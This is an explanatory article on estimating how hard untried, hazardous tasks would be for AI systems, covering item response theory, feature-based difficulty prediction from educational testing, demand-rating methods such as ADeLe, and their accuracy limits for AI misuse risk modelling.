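# Predicting the difficulty of hazardous tasks that no AI system has attempted

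## What does it mean to predict a task's difficulty before any AI has tried it?

Difficulty prediction means estimating how hard a task will be for an AI system before any system has attempted it. Designers of AI tests use it to run fewer trials. It also matters to people who estimate the risk of AI misuse, because many of the steps that lead to serious harm have never been tested on an AI system, and some of them should not be.

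To estimate the probability that an attacker with a given AI model could cause a particular harm, an analyst can divide the pathway to that harm into steps and estimate the probability of completing each one. Each step is a threat-model task, meaning something an attacker would have to complete for the harm to occur. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of how often someone starts such a sequence, the probability that the sequence is completed, and the size of the resulting harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine types of cyberattack, splitting each into stages. Past incidents supply some of the numbers for attackers without AI. For attackers with AI, the methodology paper reports a lack of direct evidence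 and relies on expert judgement and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring models. The analyst can do the same, except for steps that nobody has ever given to a model and that no benchmark contains.

### Why some steps go untried

Some trials are too dangerous to run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot test whether an amateur with an AI model can build a biological weapon, though they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test. Other trials may be illegal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or who publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. The findings may also be harmful to share, and governments often classify the relevant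 data.

Other trials are too expensive to run. Red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI help, both take a lot of skilled labour. Their results apply to one model and go out of date when the next one appears. The cost of even harmless trials adds up. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of running one agent (a language model plus the software through which it acts) on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at $350 to $500.

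Nobody knows how to score some tasks well, either. An attack on a program has succeeded if it works, but Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that a repair is harder to verify, since a patch can stop one version of an attack and leave others open, or simply disable the feature under attack. They reviewed each of their 250 repair tasks by hand so that they could trust the automatic check. A threat-model task would be even harder to score if its outcome depended on how a human target behaved.

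Researchers often test a harmless task that resembles the hazardous one, such as synthesizing a pharmaceutical instead of a weapon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) accepts the need for such proxy tasks but warns that performance on them does not always predict what happens in real settings. The aim of difficulty prediction is to estimate numerically how much harder the real task is than its proxy.

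### One scale for ability and difficulty

The number needs a scale, and the usual one comes from educational testing. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks on a single line. In its simplest member, the one-parameter or Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and the probability p of success depends only on the gap between them:

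p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The test-taker may be a pupil or an AI agent. When ability equals difficulty, the gap between them is 0 and the probability of success, p, is 0.50. When the task's difficulty is two units above the agent's ability, the gap is −2 and p is 0.12. At a gap of −4, p is 0.018.

The unit of difficulty is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Each extra logit of difficulty divides those odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the probability of success depends on the starting point. A drop from 0 to −1 logits lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.27, while a drop from −4 to −5 lowers it from 0.018 to 0.007.

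Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted this formula to eleven frontier agents, each of which attempted all 250 of the study's tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success is 77% for the top tier of agents, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lowest, which correspond to gaps of about 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 logits. For 66 tasks, the difficulty exceeds the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent's fitted chance of success is below 50%.

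Giving each agent a single ability is a strong simplification, since an agent may be good at code and poor at chemistry. Other IRT models add parameters. One adds a slope, so that success depends more sharply on ability for some tasks than for others, and another adds a floor for lucky guesses. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, tried both on 172 language models and 22 sets of questions. Neither beat the one-parameter version, probably because there were too few test-takers to estimate the extra parameters. Giving each model a separate ability for each question set improved the predictions, but only modestly. These results give the simple formula some support, at least on ordinary question-answering tasks.

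### Where b comes from, and why an untried task has none

Researchers usually estimate a task's difficulty, b, from a table of response data with one row per model and one column per task. Each cell records a success or a failure, or is blank if nobody ran that model on that task. Fitting means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded results most probable. Suppose ten models, all of ability 1, try a task once each and three succeed. A success rate of 0.3 corresponds to an ability minus difficulty of −0.85 logits, so the best-fitting b is 1.85. If the ten models had ability 3 instead, the same result would give a b of 3.85.

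Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any probability. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted 17 benchmarks together and fixed the zero point by setting the average ability to zero. A difficulty of 1.85 is therefore meaningful only relative to abilities from the same fit. Krsteski and Meyer also note that b reflects more than the intrinsic demands of the task. A broken test or an impossible instruction raises it, and prior exposure to the task in training lowers it.

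If none of the ten models succeeds, we can infer that b is well above their ability but not how far above, and the best-fitting value of b is infinite. No agent solved 20 of the 250 tasks in *CWE-bench*. Statisticians keep such estimates finite by adding a prior, an assumption made in advance about where difficulties usually lie.

An untried task is a more extreme case. Its column is empty, so every value of b fits the record equally well and the estimate depends only on the prior. Krsteski and Meyer use the same bell curve, centred on zero, for every task, so the estimate for any untried task is 0. That gives an agent of average ability a 50% chance of success, whether the task is trivial or beyond every existing agent. Standard IRT has this cold-start problem because it treats each task as an ID, as Ge and colleagues put it, and an ID with no record carries no information about difficulty.

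Examination boards face the same problem with new questions. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), they traditionally include them in live exams without counting them towards the mark, then use the answers to calibrate their difficulty. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes this pretesting as slow and costly, but says that estimating difficulty before any answers exist is still a practical challenge. An analyst predicting how difficult a hazardous task will be for AI cannot pretest it.

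### Predicting b from other tasks

She does know what her step consists of, what a person needs to know to do it, and perhaps how long it takes. If there are records of AI systems attempting tasks with similar properties, the difficulty of those tasks is a guide to the difficulty of her step.

"Without response data" refers only to the target task, since the predictor is trained on many attempts at other tasks. Ge and colleagues first fit θ and b in the ordinary way to tasks that agents have attempted. They then train a regression to predict b from a task's description. For a new task, they apply the regression to its description, subtract the predicted difficulty from an agent's known ability, and put the gap into the formula. If the regression gave the analyst's step a difficulty of 3.5 and the model had an ability of 1.5, the gap would be −2 and the probability of success 0.12.

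Training on fitted difficulties puts the output in logits, on the same scale as ability. An expert's rating of "7 out of 10" for hardness can't be subtracted from θ until other tasks with both a rating and a record of model attempts show how a 7 corresponds to difficulty for models. Even a predictor trained on fitted difficulties can lose the shared scale if those difficulties are rescaled first. Krsteski and Meyer rescale them within each benchmark, which suits their purpose of ranking candidate tasks, but the output then gives a task's position relative to its neighbours. To turn that position into a probability, an analyst would also need the average and spread of difficulty in the new group of tasks, which are unknown when no model has tried them.

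Ge and colleagues treat ability, θ, as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for its scaffold (the tools and prompts around it). So the relevant θ for a threat-model task is that of the model with whatever scaffold the attacker would use.

Researchers predict a task's difficulty from three kinds of evidence. The first is a rating on a demand rubric, a written scale that a person or a language model uses to rate how much of one ability or kind of knowledge the task requires. The second is the human baseline time, which is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete the task. The third is the task's text and materials, such as the problem statement, the accompanying files and sometimes a worked solution, which software converts into a list of numbers for a statistical model.

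### Three measures of accuracy

Researchers test a predictor by hiding the records of tasks that models have already attempted, predicting how difficult those tasks are as if they were untried, and comparing the predictions with the records. They summarise the comparison in several ways, which measure different things.

AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. If a predictor assigned 0.9 and 0.4 to two attempts that succeeded, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that failed, the success has the higher score in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every success above every failure gives 1. Every attempt involves an agent as well as a task, so information about which agents are strong raises the AUC even if the predictor has no information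 about the tasks.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the predicted order of difficulty with the actual order, without considering agents. It is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If a predictor orders four tasks from easiest to hardest as A, B, C, D and the true order is A, C, B, D, then ρ is 0.8. If the true order is D, B, C, A, then ρ is −0.8.

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates, measured across groups of attempts with similar predictions. If six of ten attempts given a 0.8 chance of success succeed, and three of ten given a 0.3 chance succeed, the gaps are 0.2 and zero, so the calibration error is 0.1. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) applied this measure to the confidence that language models express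 in their own answers to a logic task, and found many of the models badly calibrated, mostly through overconfidence. Calibration error can be calculated the same way for a difficulty predictor.

The choice of measure matters a good deal for a risk estimate. If every task in a group turns out to be 3 logits harder than predicted, the order of the tasks and of their scores stays the same, so ρ and AUC do not change. But a step that the analyst's model gave a 0.50 chance of success should have been given 0.05. Calibration error would show the mistake, but Ge and colleagues rely mainly on AUC, and Krsteski and Meyer use rank correlation for their main results. *DARE* (2026), a study of software-repair tasks, does test the absolute error of its predicted difficulties as well as their order.

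### Held-out tasks and held-out benchmarks

The result also depends on which records the researchers hide. In a test on held-out tasks, they hide some of a benchmark's tasks, and the predictor trains on the rest, which share the same style, designers and kind of scoring. The predictor trains only on other benchmarks when the test uses a held-out benchmark, because the researchers hide all of that benchmark's tasks.

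The second test, predicting difficulty on held-out benchmarks, is harder. With their full set of task features, Krsteski and Meyer reach a rank correlation of 0.399 on held-out tasks and 0.225 on held-out benchmarks. Ge and colleagues tested a predictor that combines rubric ratings with the task's text and materials on SWE-bench Pro, another collection of software tasks. Its AUC was 0.763 when trained on other SWE-bench Pro tasks and 0.674 when trained only on three other benchmarks. These AUCs are not strictly comparable because the second evaluation left out some agents. In both cases the predictor beat baselines that ignored the differences between tasks, which scored 0.656 and 0.571 respectively. IRT fitted to the actual responses scored about 0.92.

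The analyst's situation is closer to that of the held-out benchmark, because she has no record of successes and failures on neighbouring threat-model tasks to train on. Ge and colleagues advise benchmark designers to treat predictions made without such data as rough first estimates and refine them once some agents have tried the new tasks. The analyst cannot refine her estimate this way for a step that nobody is allowed to give a model.

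## How do examiners estimate the difficulty of questions nobody has answered?

Pretesting is slow and costly, so researchers in educational testing have spent decades trying to predict a question's difficulty from what it asks. The usual method goes back to Fischer, who published the linear logistic test model in 1973. His idea was that the difficulty of a question comes from the difficulty of the mental operations needed to answer it. Mislevy, Sheehan and Wingersky (1992), in *How to Equate Tests with Little or No Data*, describe his calculus example. For each question, Fischer recorded which of seven rules of differentiation a pupil needed, with a 1 for a rule that the question required and a 0 for a rule that it did not. The difficulty is then a weighted sum:

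b = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wk·fk

Here f1 to fk are the question's features, which in this example are the seven ones and zeros. The weights w1 to wk are each feature's contribution to difficulty in logits. The rest is the Rasch model, so a pupil's chance of success still depends on θ − b. Researchers estimate the weights from pupils' answers to existing questions. Once someone lists the rules a new question requires, they can use the weights to predict its difficulty.

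### A worked example, and the missing error term

Suppose a test involves only three features: the product rule, the chain rule and the derivative of a sine, with weights of 0.8, 1.2 and 0.4 logits. Differentiating sin(3x) takes the chain rule and the derivative of a sine but not the product rule, so its predicted difficulty is 0.8 × 0 + 1.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. A pupil with an ability of 2.6 is 1 logit above that, and so has a 0.73 chance of getting it right.

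Differentiating sin(x³ − 7x) takes the same two rules from the list, so the formula gives 1.6 again, although most pupils would find it harder. Fischer's model has no room for this difference. According to Mislevy and colleagues, features have explained a substantial share of the variation in difficulty in many applications of the model, but never all of it in realistic ones. In 1988 Mislevy therefore added an error term:

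b = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wk·fk + e

The error, e, is the part of a question's difficulty that its features do not explain. It averages zero, and its standard deviation, in logits, is called the residual spread, s. Researchers estimate s from questions that people have already answered. If s is 1 in the calculus example and the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of questions with the same features as sin(3x) have a difficulty between 0.6 and 2.6. The pupil's chance of success falls from 0.88 at the easy end of that range to 0.50 at the hard end.

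Leaving out e makes the prediction look too certain. The only uncertainty left is in the weights, and it shrinks as more pupils sit the test. With enough pupils, the model would give sin(x³ − 7x) a difficulty of 1.6 with almost no margin of error. The estimate would still be wrong, because the features only partly predict difficulty, however many pupils sit the test.

In *Random Item IRT Models* (2008), De Boeck fitted the model to the same data with and without an error term. The data came from 316 psychology students, who answered 24 questions about whether they would curse, scold or shout in frustrating situations. A "difficult" question here is one to which few people say yes. The features explained 87.5% of the variance in difficulty, which is unusually high, and s was only 0.4 logits. Even so, adding the error term more than doubled the standard errors of the weights, from about 0.06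 to 0.15 for two features. The model without the error term treats all 7,584 answers as separate evidence about the weights, although they concern only 24 questions.

### Equating tests with little or no data

Mislevy and colleagues used the error term to solve a problem in equating, which is working out how scores on a new version of a test compare with scores on the old one. Test publishers have to do this when they replace old questions, and it normally takes answers from a large sample of people. Two developments threatened the supply of answers. Legislators in New York wanted to limit unscored trial questions, and computers were becoming able to build a new question for each test-taker on the spot.

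Mislevy and colleagues tried their method on the reading section of a test for prospective teachers, which had appeared in eight versions of forty questions each. Two test developers rated every question for its content and the kind of thinking it required. The researchers fitted a regression to 100 questions from seven versions, then used it to predict the parameters of the 39 usable questions in the eighth version as if nobody had taken it. They checked the results against a calibration based on about 5,000 people per version.

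The ratings explained only 24% of the variance in difficulty, so they predicted the difficulty of individual questions poorly. The standard deviation of the errors was about 87% (the square root of 0.76) of the standard deviation of the difficulties. But the predicted average score at each level of ability was surprisingly close to the true one, because many of the errors cancelled out across the 39 questions. An analyst estimating the difficulty of a single step in an attack cannot rely on errors cancelling out.

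Even for the whole test, treating the predicted difficulties as exact biased the estimates of people's ability, especially for the strongest test-takers, because the predictions clustered too closely around their average. It also understated the uncertainty of those estimates, making their calculated variance about a third too small.

Mislevy and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty by replacing each question's single best-guess curve with an average over many possible curves. For each question, they drew 100 plausible sets of parameters from the predicted distribution. They calculated the chance of a correct answer under each set, at ability levels from −3 to 3, and took the average at each level. The resulting curve, called an expected response curve, is flatter than the best-guess curve.

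Mislevy and colleagues give an example in which a question's estimated difficulty is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. They use a formula similar to the logistic but based on the normal curve. If the difficulty were exactly 0, a person with an ability of 1 would have a 0.84 chance of success. Averaging over the uncertainty lowers this to 0.76. For a person with an ability of −1, averaging raises the chance from 0.16 to 0.24, because a question one unit easier than expected would raise it to 0.50, while one unit harder would lower it only to 0.02. The same asymmetry affects the estimated probability of a hard step in a risk model.

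Expected response curves removed most of the bias in the teachers' test and gave a more accurate estimate of its precision. A test with predicted parameters would need 58 questions to measure a typical person as precisely as 39 questions with known parameters. Mislevy and colleagues then added the answers of 250 people to the predictions, and the ability estimates became almost indistinguishable from those based on 5,000 or more answers per question. So a weak prediction can be a useful starting point when some response data will follow.

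### Fitting in two stages or one

For the teachers' test, Mislevy and colleagues first estimated each old question's parameters from people's answers, then regressed those estimates on the features. Ge and colleagues do the same for AI agents. The second step can use any kind of regression, and the gaps between the difficulties estimated in the first step and those predicted in the second give an estimate of s.

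The fitted difficulties are themselves estimates, which weakens this method. A simple regression gives a question with ten answers the same weight as one with a thousand, although the difficulty of the first is much less certain. Noise in the fitted difficulties also adds to the gaps, so s is too large unless the researcher corrects for it.

Alternatively, examiners can put the weighted sum directly into the Rasch formula and choose the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. They don't fit a separate difficulty for each question. A question with only one or two answers still contributes to the weights, in proportion to the information in those answers.

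*Jump-Starting Item Parameters for Adaptive Language Tests* (McCarthy, Yancey and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to the Duolingo English Test. Each question was a short passage in which the test-taker had to complete some words that were missing their second half. The features were 768 numbers that a language model called BERT produced for each passage. The researchers took each person's ability from the other parts of the exam, so they only had to fit the weights, including a second set for how sharply success on each passage depends on ability.

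The approach needed little data. The bank held 4,151 passages, and 452 exam sessions gave close to the best results in scoring test-takers, even though each passage had been answered less than once on average. Ordinary IRT needed at least 8,000 sessions to do better than treating all passages as equally hard. To test the method on new questions, McCarthy and colleagues held out 3% of the passages. The correlation between predicted and actual average scores on these passages was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Adding a second training goal, predicting the reading levels that experts had assigned to other passages, lowered the correlation to 0.52.

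Truong and colleagues applied one-stage fitting, which they called amortized calibration, to their 172 language models. Ordinary calibration requires answers from many models for each new question, so the number of answers needed grows with every question added. Truong and colleagues instead used a language model to turn the text of each question into 4,096 numbers, then fitted weights to the record of right and wrong answers. They fitted one version for each set of questions and another for all 22 sets together, adding a short description of the set to each question in the combined version. They report that amortized calibration performed about as well as ordinary calibration on both training and test data. On software tasks, however, the predictions of Ge and colleagues performed much worse than IRT fitted to real responses.

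Truong and colleagues used the same predictor to train a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. On test data, the average gap between requested and predicted difficulty was only 0.15. This small gap shows that the language model learned to write questions that the predictor rates close to the requested difficulty. Measuring how hard the questions were for other models would require those models' actual answers.

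Neither McCarthy and colleagues nor Truong and colleagues includes an error term for difficulty, so both methods give a new question a single predicted value, with no indication of how far off it might be. One-stage fitting can include this term. De Boeck estimated the weights and the residual spread together from the students' answers. Researchers who have left the term out can still estimate the error afterwards by comparing predictions with fitted difficulties on questions they held back.

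### How accurate the predictions have been on human exams

The oldest way to predict a question's difficulty is to ask people who write exam questions for a living. Mislevy and colleagues collected several tests of their judgement, and its accuracy varied widely. One experienced writer's predictions accounted for 72% of the variance in difficulty on a test of analytical reasoning. The pooled judgements of 20 trained raters accounted for 55% to 71% on three aptitude tests. The figure was 43% on analogy questions and about 20% on a test of English usage.

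Even ratings that explain 72% of the variance in difficulty leave an error about half as wide as the spread of the difficulties (the square root of 0.28 is 0.53), and at 20% the error is almost as wide as the spread. The psychologist who ran the study of 20 raters concluded that their judgement could not replace a pretest on, say, a thousand people. Studies from around 1950 had already found that raters could predict which questions would be harder but not how hard they would be in absolute terms, which an analyst needs to know to calculate a probability.

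Formulas based on features of the text have sometimes appeared to do better. In one 1981 study, surface features such as word frequency and the length of the wrong answers accounted for 55% to 94% of the variance in difficulty on 18 reading tests. The study covered 210 questions in total, or about twelve per test, according to *Item Difficulty and Response Time Prediction with Large Language Models* (Bulut, Gorgun and Tan, 2024). With so few questions, a formula with several features can fit well by chance, so a close fit is weak evidence that the formula would predict the difficulty of new questions.

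A public competition in 2024 provided a stricter test. The National Board of Medical Examiners released 667 retired questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Competitors trained their methods on 466 of the questions and predicted the difficulty of the other 201 before the organisers revealed the actual difficulties. The organisers scored entries by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual difficulty. Predicting the same difficulty for every question produced an error of 0.311, on a scale from 0 to about 1.3. Only 15 of the 43 entries did better.

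Bulut and colleagues combined 104 measures of language and readability with numbers from a language model trained on medical papers. The method looked useful when they tested it on a small group of questions held back from their own training set, where the error was 0.253 and the correlation with actual difficulty was 0.56. On the organisers' fresh questions from the same exam, the error was 0.318, slightly worse than the constant guess, and the entry came 20th. Entrants were better at predicting how long people would take to answer, with 24 of 34 entries beating a constant guess.

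The difficulty of licensing questions may be unusually hard to predict because it depends so much on whether the candidate knows a particular fact, which can't be inferred from a question's length and wording. General-purpose language models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so they might do better. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, published in December 2025, tested this with 21 models and four sets of exam questions, including the same 667 medical ones. Each model rated the difficulty of questions shown with their correct answers, without examples of questions whose difficulty was known.

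The average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the difficulty for real students was 0.28, with 0.41 on school mathematics and 0.13 on the medical questions. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged 0.44 across the four sets, ahead of the newer GPT-5 at 0.34. Many stronger models have appeared since, but within the study more capable models did not reliably give better ratings.

The models also tended to agree more with one another than with the students, and the stronger ones underestimated the questions' difficulty. Averaging several models' ratings cannot remove an error they share. On school mathematics, averaging raised the correlation from 0.56 for the best model to 0.66 for the best 14, but on the medical questions, adding weaker models immediately made the result worse.

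These ratings concern difficulty for students, whereas a risk analyst wants to know what is hard for an AI system. The researchers also checked whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it later got wrong. The average AUC was 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and GPT-5 reached 0.67. This is only indirect evidence about whether models can predict their own failures, because they were rating difficulty as a teacher or test designer would. But it suggests that asking a model how hard a task looks, without tying the answer to response data, gives little information about whether that model will succeed.

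### Simulated test-takers

Researchers can also use language models to simulate students and calculate a question's difficulty from the simulated answers. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on real students' answers, with each student's ability written into the prompt. They then trained it further to make it more likely to give answers that would earn the marks expected of a student with that ability. For each new question, the model generated answers at many levels of ability, a second model marked them, and the researchers fitted IRT to the marks as if they came from a real exam.

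The resulting estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the real difficulties on 49 reading questions and 0.39 on 50 programming questions. Using the known difficulties of the most similar questions instead gave correlations of 0.60 and 0.19. Without the second round of training, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.43, so that round raised the correlation for reading but lowered it for programming. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that the results are highly variable because each set has only about 50 questions.

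Without special training, models are poor at imitating weak students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, telling a model to answer like a struggling student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Questions that were hard for students were also often easy for the models. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were each answered correctly by over 90% of the models.

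Simulation is a reasonable shortcut for an exam board, because a model's attempt at a reading question harms nobody. But all such methods require a model to attempt the task and someone to mark the result. If the aim is to find out how difficult a task is for AI, that is an ordinary test of an AI system, and it produces the response data the analyst was trying to do without. For a threat-model task, it would mean running the very trial that was illegal, too dangerous or too hard to score. A weaker, safer model would reduce the danger, but if it always failed, the analyst would learn very little.

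## How well do ratings of cognitive demand predict success?

A language model's rating of how hard a question looks is a poor predictor of who will answer it correctly. It may work better to ask the model how much logical reasoning or how much chemistry the question requires, then use a statistical method to learn from response data how those ratings relate to success. This is close to Fischer's approach, but with graded scales instead of his ones and zeros.

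*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a method, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). It has 18 scales, each with a rubric for rating demand. Eleven scales cover thinking skills, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The other two cover features that can make a question harder without requiring more skill. These are volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in textbooks, in tests or online.

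### Rating the questions

Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high), with three example questions per level. On the attention scale, deciding whether Madrid is the capital of Spain is level 0, and finding the only blue car in a car park full of red ones is level 1. A question can score high on one scale and zero on another. The well-known puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might be level 4 for modelling minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

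Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, a sample of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who could answer a level 3 question, and for a level 4 question the sample would need to be 10,000. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

A separate scale, called unguessability, gives the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75, and a good open-ended question scores 100.

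The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on 18 rubrics, for a total of 289,944 ratings. It received one question and one rubric at a time and was told to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per rubric, with three people rating each question, and then met to settle their disagreements. They measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Agreement among the researchers averaged 0.83 before they met, and agreement between GPT-4o and the settled ratings averaged 0.86.

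The index is lenient. Its usual formula gives a score of 0.83 to two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale, so GPT-4o could differ from the human consensus by a level quite often and still score well. The researchers also found that some questions lay beyond the raters' expertise, which would be a bigger problem for specialised threat-model tasks. The rating model may also fail to rate some tasks. GPT-4o gave no usable rating for just under 1% of the questions, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them, and Zhou and colleagues dropped these questions.

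### Measuring a model's abilities

A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, Zhou and colleagues run the model on every question and then analyze each scale separately. For natural science, for example, they keep only the questions at each level on which no other demand has a higher rating, so that a different obstacle is unlikely to explain the failures. They then plot the success rate at each level and fit a falling logistic curve. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, this left 3,785 questions, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability in natural science.

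Unlike θ in the Rasch model, this measure of ability does not depend on which other models are in the data. It is also less sensitive than a benchmark score to the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If someone copied the hardest ones 500 times and added the copies to the test, its score would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would stay the same.

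Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model's ability exceeds the demand on every scale except the second, where its ability is 2 and the demand is 4. They therefore predict that the model will fail, and attribute the failure to its lack of ability on that scale.

Turning this comparison into a probability is harder. One formula applies the logistic function to the gap between ability and demand on each scale, then averages the results, with an extra term for guessing. In the example, the four gaps give 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. Without the guessing term, their geometric average is 0.52, which does not clearly predict failure. Averaging lets strong abilities make up for a weak one, even if the question requires the weak one. On the full set of questions, the best version of this formula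 had an AUC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11.

### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues got better results by training a random forest for each of 15 language models. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts questions into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above level 3. It then predicts the model's chance of success on a new question from its success rate on the training questions in the same group. The inputs are the 18 demand ratings and the unguessability score.

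The questions came from 63 tasks (groups of similar questions, such as the chemistry questions in one benchmark) in 20 benchmarks. The researchers held out individual questions in one test, whole tasks in another and whole benchmarks in a third. For comparison, they trained two predictors on the questions' text, without ratings. One was a random forest that used the average of the words' numerical representations, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the AUC followed by the calibration error, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

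| Hidden from the predictor | Demand ratings | Word representations | Retrained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.12 |

Each predictor covers only one model, so differences in strength between models can't raise its AUC. A predictor that didn't use the questions would score 0.5. The ratings were no better than the retrained Llama at ranking individual hidden questions, but they outperformed it when the questions came from a new benchmark.

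However, a hidden benchmark was sometimes similar to benchmarks in the training data. The 20 benchmarks came from nine sources, and six of them belonged to one collection about reasoning with dates and times. When one of those six was hidden, others from the collection could still be in the training data.

Some of the accuracy came from features other than skill or knowledge. With only atypicality, volume and unguessability as inputs, the predictor scored 0.74 on individual hidden questions and 0.64 on hidden benchmarks. With only the other 16 ratings, it scored 0.83 and 0.73, so the ratings of thinking and knowledge can provide most of the accuracy on their own. That is useful for a threat-model task, which usually has no multiple-choice options to make it guessable.

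The predictions for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, lost the most accuracy on hidden benchmarks. The AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.81 on hidden tasks to 0.71 on hidden benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.85 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall decline. The first is that 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands, so a hidden benchmark may contain combinations that were rare in the predictor's training data. They expect that training data covering more combinations would bring accuracy back to the level for individual questions, but they had not tested this. The second is that there were too few extremely hard questions, so the strongest models seldom failed and the predictor had few of their failures to learn from. Both problems would affect an analyst,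 whose step may combine demands that ordinary exam questions test separately, and who is most concerned with the strongest models.

### What the calibration error may hide

The low calibration error on hidden benchmarks, 0.04, depends on how the researchers combined the predictions. They sorted the predictions into ten equal-width bins and published one figure per model for each test. They did not break the figure down by benchmark or say whether they had pooled the predictions for all the hidden benchmarks before calculating it.

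Pooling results across benchmarks could mask level errors, which are errors shared by all tasks of one kind. Suppose a predictor gives every question in two hidden benchmarks of equal size a 0.6 chance of success, and the model answers 40% of the first benchmark and 80% of the second correctly. The pooled success rate is 60%, so the pooled calibration error is zero, even though the predictions for each benchmark are off by 0.2.

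The results slightly suggest that the researchers did pool the predictions. For the seven most accurate models, the predictor based on word representations had an AUC between 0.39 and 0.46 on hidden benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. Pooling can cause this. When researchers hide a hard benchmark, the remaining questions are easier on average, so a predictor with little real information tends to be too optimistic about the hard benchmark. When they hide an easy one, it tends to be too pessimistic. If they then rank all the predictions together, the order is partly reversed. But a predictor can also do worse than guessing because it has learned patterns that mislead it on new benchmarks, so these scores don't prove that the researchers pooled.

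Without a breakdown by benchmark, an analyst cannot tell from the 0.04 how far off the predictions would be for one new kind of task. Even an error of only 0.04 could matter a great deal for her step. If the true probability were 0.01, the prediction would be 0.05, which is five times too high.

### One model at a time, or one difficulty

ADeLe gives the probability that a particular AI model will succeed, which is the input required for a risk model, rather than a difficulty, b. The analyst would run the AI model on the battery of questions and train a random forest on the results. The training took Zhou and colleagues about four seconds on a laptop processor. She would then have her step rated and put the ratings into the forest, without anyone having to attempt the step. She would have to run the battery again for the next AI model, though a reduced version with 6,179 questions gives nearly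 the same ability profiles.

A single difficulty for each task would let her compare many models, including ones that had never taken the battery but whose θ she knew from other tests. She could calculate it with Fischer's weighted sum, using the ratings as features and the same weights for all models. Ge and colleagues do something similar with ratings of coding tasks. Zhou and colleagues did not fit a shared difficulty, but they tried a separate weighted sum for each model. This scored 0.71 on hidden benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for the random forests. For o1, the weighted sum scored only 0.61.

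The analyst could also work backwards from the forests' predictions. Suppose one model has an ability of 2 and a predicted chance of success of 0.50, so the gap is 0 and b is 2. Another has an ability of 3 and a predicted chance of 0.27, so the gap is −1 and b is 4. If she used the average, 3, she would be too pessimistic about the first model and too optimistic about the second.

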